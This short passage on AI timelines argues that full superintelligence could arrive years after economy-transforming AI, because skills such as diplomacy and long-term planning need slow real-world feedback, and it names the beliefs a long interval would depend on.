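A complex design could instead make full superintelligence arrive much later without delaying the AI that transforms the economy. Suppose that in 2029 companies transform the economy with AI that is good only at work it can practise with quick feedback. Full superintelligence must also be good at diplomacy and long-term research planning, and each round of design for these skills takes two years because engineers must wait to see how real decisions turn out. Full superintelligence then arrives no earlier than 2037 if engineers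 need four more rounds, or 2045 if they need eight.

But the interval would shrink if the AI of 2029 found a way to learn diplomacy from historical records or simulations, without waiting for new outcomes. So someone who expects a long interval has to believe both that most valuable work doesn't require the missing abilities and that AI without them can't quickly find a way to gain them.
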